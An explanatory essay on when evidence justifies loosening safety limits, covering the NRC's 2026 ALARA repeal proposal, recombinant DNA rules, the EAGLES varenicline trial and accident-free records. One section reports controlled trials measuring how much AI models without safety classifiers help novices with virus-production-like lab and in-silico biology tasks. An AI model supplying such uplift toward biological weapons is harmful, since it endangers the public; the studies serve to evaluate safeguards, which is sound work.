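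The result also depends on the price. If small doses do only half as much harm as the NRC's figure assumes, the price should be $2,600, and the $3,000 shield is no longer worth buying for a single repair. Inflation has the opposite effect. US prices have risen by more than a third since 2014, so $5,200 then is about $7,000 now. The ALARA rule doesn't set a price, so operators choose their own, and the NRC says nuclear plants generally choose one well above $5,200.

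### From the 2015 petitions to the 2026 proposal

In February 2015 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received three petitions asking it to stop basing its standards on LNT. The petitioners relied heavily on hormesis, the theory that small doses are good for people. They wanted the NRC to double the workers' limit to 100 mSv a year, raise the public limit from 1 mSv to 100 mSv, abolish ALARA, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women.

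The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021, finding that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. Some members of the public had complained that ALARA imposed excessive costs and held back the nuclear industry. The NRC replied that employers only had to take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose.

The agency had also resisted calls for stricter limits. The ICRP recommends that workers receive no more than 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years. In 2012 the NRC's commissioners rejected a staff proposal to start work towards a lower limit for workers. In 2016 they abandoned a wider update of the radiation rules, saying the existing ones gave adequate protection.

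On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to expand US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Section 5(b) directed the NRC to "reconsider reliance on" both LNT and ALARA, which it described as "predicated on LNT", and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed cut-offs. This wording did not require the NRC to reach a particular conclusion.

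The Energy Department acted first and dropped ALARA in early 2026. According to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, the department's authority over radiation standards generally extends only to its own employees, contractors and federal facilities. The NRC's rules also cover commercial nuclear plants, hospitals and universities.

The NRC announced its own proposal on July 1, 2026. It published the text on July 15 and took comments until August 31 (Greenberg Traurig, *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, 2026). Senator Patty Murray asked for more time, but the NRC's chairman refused in a letter ten days before the deadline, calling the 45-day period sufficient and mentioning a public meeting on August 10 (Nieh, 2026).

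The final rule is late. The executive order set an 18-month deadline of November 23, 2026, and an early NRC schedule gave that date for this rule. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, listed the expected date as December 31, and by September it had changed the date to February 17, 2027. The NRC has finished other work under the order, including an October rule on the use of government test data in reactor licensing (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). But at the start of December 2026 it had not issued a final radiation rule, so ALARA still applied to the plants and hospitals it regulates.

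### The graded approach

Under the proposal, the annual limits would remain at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. The NRC would delete ALARA and substitute a "graded approach to dose management". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes the definition, under which precautions increase as doses pass fixed thresholds, "to provide reasonable assurance that the applicable regulatory limit is not exceeded". The NRC gives these examples:

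| Expected dose in a year | What the employer or operator does |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 1 mSv | Trains the worker in radiation safety |
| Worker, above 5 mSv | Measures that worker's dose |
| Worker, above 50 mSv | Uses a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
| Member of the public, 0.25 mSv or more | Compares the costs and benefits of reducing the dose |

Employers already have to provide the training and the measurements. These make it less likely that someone will exceed the limit by accident, but radiation badges only measure exposure and don't reduce it. Whether workers who receive between 5 and 50 mSv get extra shielding would depend largely on guidance the NRC planned to publish later. The agency intends to let employers decline any protective measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided.

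For the valve repair, this seems to be the same calculation as before, but the result may differ if the shield is cheap. Under ALARA, a manager who can avoid 0.9 person-rem for $3,000 should do so. The NRC now wants to require reductions below the limits only if they are reasonable and also help employers stay within the limits. Workers who receive 2 mSv are already far below the 50 mSv limit, so the shield wouldn't help their employer comply. The manager could arguably leave it out even if it cost $500. The NRC could remove this doubt by requiring any measure that costs less than the benchmark.

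The agency also argues that the international concept of "optimization" has replaced ALARA. But the International Atomic Energy Agency glossary it quotes defines optimization as the process of making doses as low as reasonably achievable, so changing the term doesn't remove the duty to reduce doses when doing so is cheap.

### Where people could receive more radiation

The annual limits would stay the same, but several other changes would allow higher doses:

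| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, in an exceptional year | Up to 100 mSv, with a check of lifetime dose | Up to 100 mSv, with a check of the past five years |
| Member of the public, with special permission | Up to 5 mSv a year | No fixed maximum |
| Neighbour most exposed to airborne releases | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.25 mSv a year, or more if reductions cost too much |
| Adult caring for a radioactive patient in hospital | 5 mSv | 20 mSv |
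| Adult caring for the patient after discharge | 5 mSv | 50 mSv per course of treatment |
| Calculated dose from certain reactor accidents | 25 or 63 mSv | 100 mSv |

Since 1991, a procedure has let workers exceed the annual limit of 50 mSv, but no employer has ever reported using it. It requires the employer to establish the worker's lifetime exposure, and it caps the extra doses over a career at five times the annual limit. The new "planned occupational dose limit extension" would let workers exceed the annual limit by using unused allowance from earlier years, as long as their total over five years did not exceed 250 mSv. A worker who had received 45 mSv in each of the past four years could therefore receive 70 mSv this year. One who had received 10 mSv a year would have 210 mSv left but could receive only 100 mSv this year. The employer would have to approve the dose in writing beforehand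 and explain the risks. Minors and women who had declared a pregnancy could not take part.

This extension would not raise a worker's maximum dose over a long career, which would still average 50 mSv a year. Under LNT, 100 mSv this year and nothing next year carries about the same risk as 50 mSv in each. But the change would allow a worker to receive in one year the maximum dose that the ICRP recommends over five. It would also give employers less reason to buy shielding or divide a job among more people. The NRC regards this as an advantage, because such precautions can cost more than the risk justifies.

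Any operator could apply for a public dose limit above 1 mSv, either for visitors and delivery drivers on its land or for people outside the fence. The operator would have to show why it needed the higher limit and for how long, how it would control the doses, and why people would still be safe. The NRC expects to approve higher limits outside the fence mainly for short periods or small populations. It asked for comments on whether to write such restrictions into the rule or its guidance.

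The change for airborne releases would add little risk for any one person. The NRC estimates that exposure to 0.1 mSv a year for 70 years gives a person an extra 0.035% risk of fatal cancer, which rises to about 0.09% at 0.25 mSv a year. It is less clear who needs the change. When the EPA examined 412 facilities for an earlier rule, most exposed their neighbours to no more than 0.01 mSv a year, and none exceeded 0.1. If that is still true, existing facilities can probably meet the stricter 0.1 mSv figure with little more than paperwork.

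The relaxation for caregivers is the best justified of these. A husband who cares for his wife after radioactive treatment accepts the risk knowingly, and both of them benefit, so the justification doesn't depend on showing that radiation is less dangerous than it seemed.

The NRC does, however, justify the 100 mSv figure for accidents partly by citing a reasonable likelihood that scientists have overestimated the cancer risk below that dose. It also cites cells' ability to adapt to radiation in support of the change in airborne releases. Yet the agency had concluded that the same biology was not enough to replace LNT, and the newer studies of workers and children are evidence against a smaller risk. These two changes therefore need more scientific support than the repeal of ALARA does.

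### What experience with a rule can justify

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that, in practice, ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") no longer limits dose reductions to what is reasonable. It says employers can't tell when they have done enough and could face penalties if an inspector disagrees, so they adopt any available reduction, however small the dose. Its main evidence is that plants vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and generally spend far more than the agency's own benchmark. It also calls ALARA "susceptible" to selective enforcement, which is a weaker claim than that inspectors have enforced it selectively.

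Evidence like this can justify relaxing the limit even for someone who fully accepts LNT and hasn't changed their estimate of the hazard, because it shows that the limit costs more than people thought. If a plant spends $20,000 to avert each person-rem, and the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, it pays $40 million for each fatal cancer it prevents. The same money could almost certainly save more lives elsewhere. Excessive caution can also do harm by making nuclear power too expensive to compete with fuels that pollute the air.

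But it is uncertain how much of the overspending the rule causes. In 2021 the NRC said that ALARA demanded only reasonable measures, and in 2026 it still described this reading as correct. Plants have other reasons to keep doses low. The industry compares them by the total dose their workers receive, and if a plant's best welder reaches the plant's own dose limit halfway through a repair, it has to find another welder. If motives like these explain most of the spending, abolishing ALARA will neither save much money nor raise doses much.

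The NRC's savings estimate is consistent with this. The agency expects the whole proposal, including the changes to other rules, to save the industry about $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the more than 90 US power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The agency also expects about 37,000 fewer hours of paperwork a year, nearly 90% of them in industrial radiography, the use of radiation to inspect metal parts. Most of this reduction in paperwork has little to do with excessive shielding.

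The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, some of which could be large. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects clearer rules to help companies design and build small reactors faster, according to the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026). If a clearer rule led to even one additional reactor, the benefits might exceed all the savings in the estimate. But experience at existing plants can't confirm this prediction about future ones.

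Even if the complaints about vagueness are right, they don't justify dropping the duty itself. The NRC could keep ALARA and define "reasonable" as $5,200 per person-rem, or any other figure it could defend. Operators would then know when they had reduced doses enough, and inspectors would have less room to disagree with them. The NRC rejected a clarification because it did not expect one to solve the problem for good. That doubt has some basis, since the ICRP warned as early as 1977 against relying too heavily on deliberately cautious risk estimates, apparently to little effect. But a binding number would be much harder to ignore than the ICRP's warning.

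### Whether doses would rise towards the limits

Critics of the proposal, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, fear that doses will drift up towards the legal limits without ALARA. According to McDermott, the NRC answers that the limits are far below the levels associated with health effects, and that it expects the remaining standards and industry practice to limit exposure. Existing operators could continue as before, because programmes that satisfy the current rules would also satisfy the new ones, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Nieh told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity".

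The NRC (2026) also makes the claim about the limits in its July press release. The claim is fair for the public limit but much less convincing for workers, who in two years could legally receive more than the total doses at which the INWORKS study found extra cancer deaths. In its proposal, the NRC describes the annual worker limits as tools for managing risk over a lifetime, not as boundaries between safe and harmful doses. It also says that workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limit, and attributes this to precautions that mostly grew out of ALARA. Past low doses therefore can't show that workers would be as safe without ALARA.

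The proposal would save an estimated $10.5 million a year, including savings to state regulators and the NRC itself. The NRC values each person-rem at $5,200, so about 2,000 extra person-rem a year, or about one extra fatal cancer, would cancel those savings. Doses would rise by that much if 10,000 workers received an average of 2 mSv a year more than they do now, an increase equal to one twenty-fifth of the legal limit.

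Existing plants may well avoid such a rise, since their shielding and procedures are already in place. New reactors are more worrying, because a designer who chooses thinner walls affects workers' doses for decades, and restoring ALARA later would not change walls already built. The relaxation would be partly irreversible for these reactors, which strengthens the case for settling the new guidance before anyone designs a reactor around it.

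Checking whether doses were rising would require good records, but the NRC proposes to collect fewer of them. It would no longer require reports of workers' doses below a certain level, and it would replace the current reporting criteria for unplanned overexposures with five-year assessments. Operators with low emissions would keep their data for inspectors instead of sending in annual reports. The NRC would also require states that regulate radioactive materials to adopt a rule essentially identical to its own. If some states could keep ALARA, researchers could compare doses there with doses elsewhere.

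### What a court would ask

The leading US case on repealing a safety rule is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government decided to require new cars to have airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. A new administration repealed the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. Manufacturers had planned to equip nearly all cars with automatic belts, most of which people could easily detach, so the regulator doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary because the regulator had not considered requiring airbags alone and had not properly explained why people would fail to use the belts.

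The Court held that repealing a rule must meet the same legal test as adopting one. The agency must examine the relevant evidence, consider important aspects of the problem, and explain how the facts connect to its decision. Uncertainty about a rule's benefits does not by itself justify repealing it.

Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television, an agency generally doesn't need a better justification for changing a policy than for adopting it. The agency must acknowledge the change, have good reasons for it, stay within the law, and believe that the new policy is better, though it doesn't have to convince a court of that. It must explain itself in more detail if it now relies on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have made serious commitments based on the old policy.

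Some statutes make it harder to relax a limit. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, every revised drinking water standard must protect people's health at least as well as the old one. The EPA therefore couldn't raise the arsenic limit from 10 back to 50 parts per billion merely because the lower limit had proved expensive. It might be able to defend a higher limit if new research showed that the extra arsenic was harmless, since people would be no less protected. Under the Clean Air Act, if the EPA relaxes a national air quality standard, areas that had not yet met the old standard must keep controls at least as strict as before.

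The Atomic Energy Act, which governs the NRC, has no general ban on weakening a rule, but it requires adequate protection of the public. In 1987, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when demanding anything beyond that. The NRC describes the dose limits alone as adequate. If they are, ALARA is an extra precaution, and the agency may drop it to save money. A challenger could reply that a worker limit two and a half times the ICRP's recommended average was acceptable only because ALARA kept actual doses far below it.

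The NRC can point out that it has not reversed its scientific findings and still considers LNT the best available model. It openly admits the change in policy, and experience with a rule is a legitimate reason for one. But when it denied the petitions in 2021, it had heard the complaints about cost and still defended ALARA as requiring only reasonable measures. A court could ask what the agency has since learned about how employers apply the rule, and how good the evidence is. The executive order would not be a sufficient answer. In *State Farm*, four justices wrote that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits, but the agency still has to carry out that reassessment and explain it.

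Challengers would probably also argue that the NRC could have kept ALARA and added a fixed price per person-rem. The NRC did consider clarifying ALARA, whereas the car regulator had ignored airbags. A court would have to decide whether the NRC's reason for rejecting a clarification also applies to a binding price. The NRC can still address this alternative, because courts normally review a rule only once it is final.

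The EPA would also have to assess the change in airborne releases, because it relies on the NRC's standard to control these emissions under the Clean Air Act. To keep relying on it, the EPA must find that the standard provides an "ample margin of safety". Since 1989 the EPA has generally presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person is acceptable. The NRC calculates that the current standard allows a risk of 3.5 in 10,000 and that the new one would allow nearly 9. It argues that both are tiny compared with the 20% risk of dying of cancer that Americans already face, but the EPA would have to make its own decision.

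## Controlled trials designed to test whether a restriction is needed

Nobody knows how much of the low radiation exposure at US nuclear plants is due to ALARA, because no comparable US plants have operated without it. A controlled trial provides such a comparison by lifting a restriction for only some participants, chosen at random.

### Deciding in advance what would count

The usual alternative to a controlled trial is to wait for reports of harm, which are hard to interpret. After the stop-smoking drug varenicline went on sale in the United States in 2006, some users became agitated, depressed or suicidal. But giving up nicotine can itself make people agitated and miserable, and the reports don't show how many of these smokers would have felt the same if they had quit without the drug.

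Comparing the medical records of people who did and didn't take the drug is better, but a warning label can distort the comparison. If the label leads doctors to steer sicker patients away from the drug, the remaining users will look unusually healthy. Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*, give this as one reason why reassuring studies of medical records had not settled the matter. Choosing at random who gets the drug removes this distortion.

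A trial also lets people agree, before they see the results, on what counts as harm and how much extra harm would justify keeping the limit. Without that agreement, opponents of the limit can dismiss a bad result as chance, and supporters can always ask for a bigger study.

The agreed condition for dropping a warning affects how large a trial the manufacturer has reason to run. If the regulator promises to drop the warning when a trial finds "no significant difference" between the groups, a small trial is more likely to pass than a large one, because it would probably miss a real difference. If the trial must instead rule out more than 2 extra cases of harm per 100 users, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 2, a small trial will usually fail because its interval is wide. A manufacturer who wants the warning removed then has a reason to pay for a large trial.

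### Tumour-virus DNA in gut bacteria

In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might give people cancer. The debate that followed led to a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, on the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

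In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the scientists it supported. The guidelines banned some experiments and sorted the rest by apparent danger. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. These estimates were largely guesswork. At a public hearing described in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Roy Curtiss, a leading scientist in the field, pointed out that people might think researchers had a vested interest in the rules because they did the experiments themselves. He wanted NIH to consult a wider group, but the final guidelines mostly followed the scientists' advice.

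Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH then tested the original fear in mice. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. Infected mice produce antibodies, so a blood test detects infection even when the mouse isn't ill. If bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect any animal with that virus, the team should have seen it with polyoma and mice. The guidelines allowed such work only under strict containment, so the team used a maximum-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former biological weapons centre in Maryland.

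The researchers fed some mice living bacteria that carried one copy of the polyoma DNA, and injected others with the same bacteria. None of these mice became infected. But some mice became infected when injected with material from a bacterial virus that carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined together. A single copy is broken where it meets the surrounding DNA, whereas a joined pair contains a complete set of viral genes. Even the joined pair was far less infectious than polyoma virus.

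People who wanted looser rules compared these results with those for the ordinary polyoma virus, which laboratories already handled, and concluded that putting its DNA into bacteria made it much safer. Critics compared them with ordinary bacterial viruses, which can't infect mice with polyoma, and concluded that the technique had created a new route of infection. Both comparisons were accurate, and there was no agreed standard for choosing between them. The experiments also covered only one kind of danger. They didn't test, for example, whether bacteria might produce a toxin or a hormone inside someone's gut.

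The polyoma results came too late to explain the first major relaxation. In January 1978, virologists met at Ascot, England, and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in weakened bacteria was generally no more dangerous than handling the virus itself. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, NIH adopted the Ascot recommendations with a few changes in December 1978. The new guidelines also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. The main polyoma papers appeared in March 1979. NIH officials may have heard about the results earlier, because its own scientists did the work, but the Ascot recommendations did not depend on them.

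NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. In January 1980 it moved most experiments with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to the lowest containment level. By then the mouse results supported relaxation, as did evidence that K-12 survives poorly in the human gut and several years of laboratory work without any known illness. Expert judgement seems to have driven the largest early step, while the experiments made it easier to defend that step and to take later ones. Curtiss's worry about vested interests applies to the loosening as well as to the original rules, because many of the experts wanted to do the research. The mouse experiments were valuable partly because their results did not depend on anyone's opinion. If mice had caught polyoma from eating the bacteria, the relaxation would have been very hard to defend.

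### A trial that a regulator ordered

In 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about serious psychiatric side effects for varenicline and bupropion. Pfizer sells varenicline as Chantix, and GlaxoSmithKline sells bupropion, an antidepressant, as Zyban to help people quit smoking. The FDA also ordered the two companies to run a large trial to find out how common these effects were.

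Pfizer tried to have the warning removed in 2014, before the trial ended, citing studies of medical records and a combined analysis of smaller trials. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA*, Natasha Chen, an FDA epidemiologist, replied that the records were too limited to conclude that the drug was safe, and that the trial would probably reveal more. The agency's advisers recommended keeping the warning.

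The EAGLES trial ran from 2011 to 2015 at 140 centres in 16 countries. Researchers randomly assigned 8,144 smokers who wanted to quit to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, and followed them for 12 more. About half had a psychiatric illness, most often depression or bipolar disorder. Every participant took two kinds of pill and wore a patch. At least two of the three were dummies, so neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting which treatment. At each visit, interviewers asked 25 questions about psychiatric symptoms.

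The main outcome was the share of people who had at least one moderate or severe psychiatric event. These are the results, with differences in percentage points and 95% confidence intervals:

| | Placebo | Nicotine patch | Varenicline | Bupropion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric illness | 2.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Difference from placebo | | −0.21 (−1.54 to 1.12) | −1.28 (−2.40 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−1.37 to 1.21) |
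| Psychiatric illness | 4.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Difference from placebo | | 0.37 (−1.53 to 2.26) | 1.59 (−0.42 to 3.59) | 1.78 (−0.24 to 3.81) |

The result is very reassuring for smokers without psychiatric illness. Those on varenicline had fewer events than those on placebo, though this may be due to chance. Among smokers with psychiatric illness, both drugs may have caused some harm. The best estimate for varenicline is 16 extra events per 1,000 people, but the data are compatible with anything from 4 fewer to 36 more.

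The researchers chose the trial's outcome measure and size in advance. About 2,000 people per treatment would let them estimate a 75% rise in events to within 1.59 percentage points. But they didn't set the largest increase in events that would be acceptable, and the study had no specific hypothesis to test, according to MDedge's *FDA panel gives nod to removing boxed warning on varenicline*. If the FDA had required proof of no more than 2 extra events per 100 people, both drugs would have passed for people without a psychiatric illness and failed for people with one. If the limit had been 4 per 100, both would have passed for both groups.

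Beard, Jackson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on EAGLES, later measured how strongly the data favoured "no effect" over a rise in risk of around 75% (*Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events*, 2021). For varenicline, the data were about 12 times as probable under "no effect" in people without a psychiatric illness, but only about twice as probable in people with one. Someone who initially gave the rise a 20% probability should therefore lower that to 2% for people without a psychiatric illness and to about 12% for people with one.

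The FDA had good reason to accept that remaining doubt, because varenicline helps people quit smoking. According to the FDA (2016), 18% of smokers with psychiatric illness who took varenicline had stopped smoking by week 9 and stayed off cigarettes through week 24, compared with 13% on the patch and 8% on placebo. For every 1,000 people treated, varenicline therefore helped about 100 more to quit than placebo did, with perhaps 16 extra psychiatric events. Few of those events were severe. Among people with psychiatric illness, 14 of the 1,026 who took varenicline and 13 of the 1,015 who took placebo had a severe event.

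In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning from varenicline's label and the matching language from bupropion's boxed warning. It said that the risk was lower than it had suspected but still present, especially in people with a history of mental illness. Both labels kept their ordinary warning sections, with the trial's results added, and pharmacists still gave patients a leaflet about the risks.

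### Doubts about what EAGLES counted

In September 2016, ten of the FDA's outside advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, four to change it and five to keep it as it was. Much of the disagreement was about how the researchers had measured harm.

The main outcome combined 16 kinds of symptom, from agitation to suicide. Because quitting often causes mild distress, the researchers counted anxiety, depression, hostility and "feeling abnormal" only if they were severe, and the other 12 if they were at least moderate. Combining symptoms gives a trial more statistical power, but the result then depends on the severity thresholds the researchers choose. The FDA separately counted "clinically significant" events. Among people with psychiatric illness, it found them in 12.2% of those on varenicline and 9.5% of those on placebo. The difference of 2.7 percentage points has a 95% interval of very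 roughly 0 to 5.4, so it is on the edge of statistical significance. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a systematic review that counted psychiatric events of any severity, concluded that bupropion causes more of them, even though more than 95% of its data on the question came from EAGLES.

Critics also questioned the quality of the data. The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, notes that nobody had validated the scale the researchers used to record side effects. The FDA had asked for a detailed account of each event, including the patient's own words, but Celia Winchell, who led the agency's clinical team, complained that many accounts seemed computer-generated and were unusually uninformative. Citeline's *Pfizer's Chantix Warning May Remain As FDA Raises Trial Concerns* reports that the agency's reviewers asked whether Pfizer's payments to investigators might indicate bias. In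 Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Advisory Committee Split on Black-Box Warning on Varenicline (CHANTIX)* (2017), the consumer group Public Citizen cited widespread inconsistencies in how researchers detected side effects as a main reason to keep the warning.

Careless measurement is a more serious problem in a safety trial than in a test of whether a drug works. If interviewers miss half the events in every group, the measured difference between the groups is also halved. This makes it harder for a company to show that its drug works, but easier to show that its drug is safe. Hiding from investigators who received which drug doesn't prevent this. In this case the damage was probably limited, because the overall result held when the FDA left out the data it considered unreliable.

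FDAnews reported in *FDA Panels Support Removal of Black Box Label for Pfizer’s Chantix* (2016) that some advisers thought the trial was too small to draw any conclusions about suicide, and they were right. The only person who died by suicide during the trial was taking the placebo. But if varenicline caused 1 suicide in every 1,000 users, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none among the 2,016 people who took it. The researchers also excluded anyone whose illness was unstable or who seemed likely to attempt suicide, so the trial provides little evidence about the smokers doctors would worry about most.

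According to Pink Sheet's *Removing Pfizer's Chantix Boxed Warning A One-Off, Committee Says*, even advisers who supported removing the warning didn't want the decision to become a precedent for other drugs.

### Novices in a laboratory, with and without AI

AI developers restrict what their models reveal about some areas of biology because a model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Whether such a restriction is needed depends on uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the model than with other available tools. Researchers can measure uplift by giving some novices AI models and the internet, and others only the internet.

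*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitated the work of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block risky requests, so the trial roughly imitated what would happen if developers removed these filters. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

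Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the effect of AI might have been anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

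The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17%. If AI has no effect, a null result is therefore only 1.5 times as likely as it would be with the smaller increase, and 3.5 times as likely as with the larger one.

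Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, modest help seems more likely than none.

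AI helps novices much more on problems they can solve at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets using only the internet, and novices with AI did better than them on three. The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial because the researchers assigned people at random only for the programming problems, and ten participants did all the written ones, alternating between working with and without AI.

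The two results are compatible. Answering a question about an experiment is different from keeping cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model. Novices also made poor use of the AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help.

### Whether such a null result justifies fewer restrictions

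The laboratory trial is a weak reason for a developer to remove its biology filters, partly because the trial was small. To have a 95% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 12%, it would have needed about 550 people in each group, seven times as many as it had. The feared harm is enormous compared with the benefit of answering a few more biology questions, so a developer needs at least that much statistical power before giving a null result much weight.

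The participants' situation also differed from a real attacker's, in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They worked fixed hours for eight weeks and had to promise not to study at home. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A determined attacker could spend years on the work and learn to use the models far better. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain everything alone and make all the steps work together.

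Finally, AI models improve faster than researchers can run trials. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by the end of that year developers had replaced every model in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do. A null result can apply to another model only if that model is no more capable than those in the trial and its users are no more skilled. It might support lighter restrictions on a small, cheap model that performs like the best ones of mid-2025. For a stronger model, someone must first compare its abilities with those of the older models, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

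Developers have tightened restrictions on weaker evidence than this. Earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues, yet Anthropic's own trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But a small study that finds an effect is much stronger evidence than one that finds none, so a developer can't justify lifting a restriction just by repeating the kind of study that led to it.

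### Harms that a trial cannot reach

EAGLES came close to settling the question for smokers without psychiatric illness because the feared harm was easy to study in a trial. Psychiatric side effects appear within weeks and affect a few people in every hundred, so a few thousand volunteers were enough. Most of these effects are temporary, so the trial was ethical. The volunteers were similar to the people who later took the drug, and the drug has not changed since. The trial would have left little room for dispute if it had used a validated measure of harm and set a threshold for acceptable risk beforehand.

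A trial can't detect a harm that takes decades to appear, such as the cancers people feared from saccharin, or one that is very rare. If a drug kills 1 user in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 people taking it has a 98% chance of seeing no deaths from the drug.

Researchers can't ethically run a trial of a feared catastrophe, so they test one of the steps that could lead to it. Rowe and Martin tested whether bacteria could pass a virus to mice, and Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the laboratory work. A failure at one step is strong evidence of safety only if that step can't be bypassed. For example, an attacker who can't learn laboratory skills from an AI model might recruit someone who already has them.

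Deliberate harm is also hard to study in a trial, because a trial measures the average effect on its participants, while the danger comes from a few unusual people. Suppose an AI model is useless to most novices but would enable 1 in 1,000 of them to succeed. A trial with 77 people in its AI group would have a 93% chance of including no such person. A developer could learn more about the worst case by recruiting skilled, highly motivated participants, but even they would follow the study's rules and stop when it ended.

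## What an accident-free record shows

When nobody can run a trial, people who want a limit loosened often point to years of operation under it without an injury. The strength of that evidence depends on how many chances there were for something to go wrong, and on whether the limit itself prevented accidents.

### What a run without failures rules out

Suppose a system has run N times without failing, and each run had the same, independent chance e of failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − e)^N. Statisticians exclude a failure rate "at 95% confidence" if it would produce a record this clean no more than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't exclude is therefore the one for which

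(1 − e)^N = 0.05.

At 95% confidence, ten trials without a failure are consistent with any failure rate up to 26%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 such trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the upper limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not excluded | Shortcut (3/N) |
|---|---|---|
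| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what people knew beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. A record just long enough to exclude a rate is 20 times as likely if the system never fails as if it fails at that rate. Under the decision rule described earlier, a regulator might need this ratio to reach 25 before loosening a limit, which would take about 320 failure-free trials if the feared rate were 1%.

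For rare harms, the accident-free record needed becomes impractically long. In 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A company would have to drive self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe, according to a RAND Corporation calculation discussed in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

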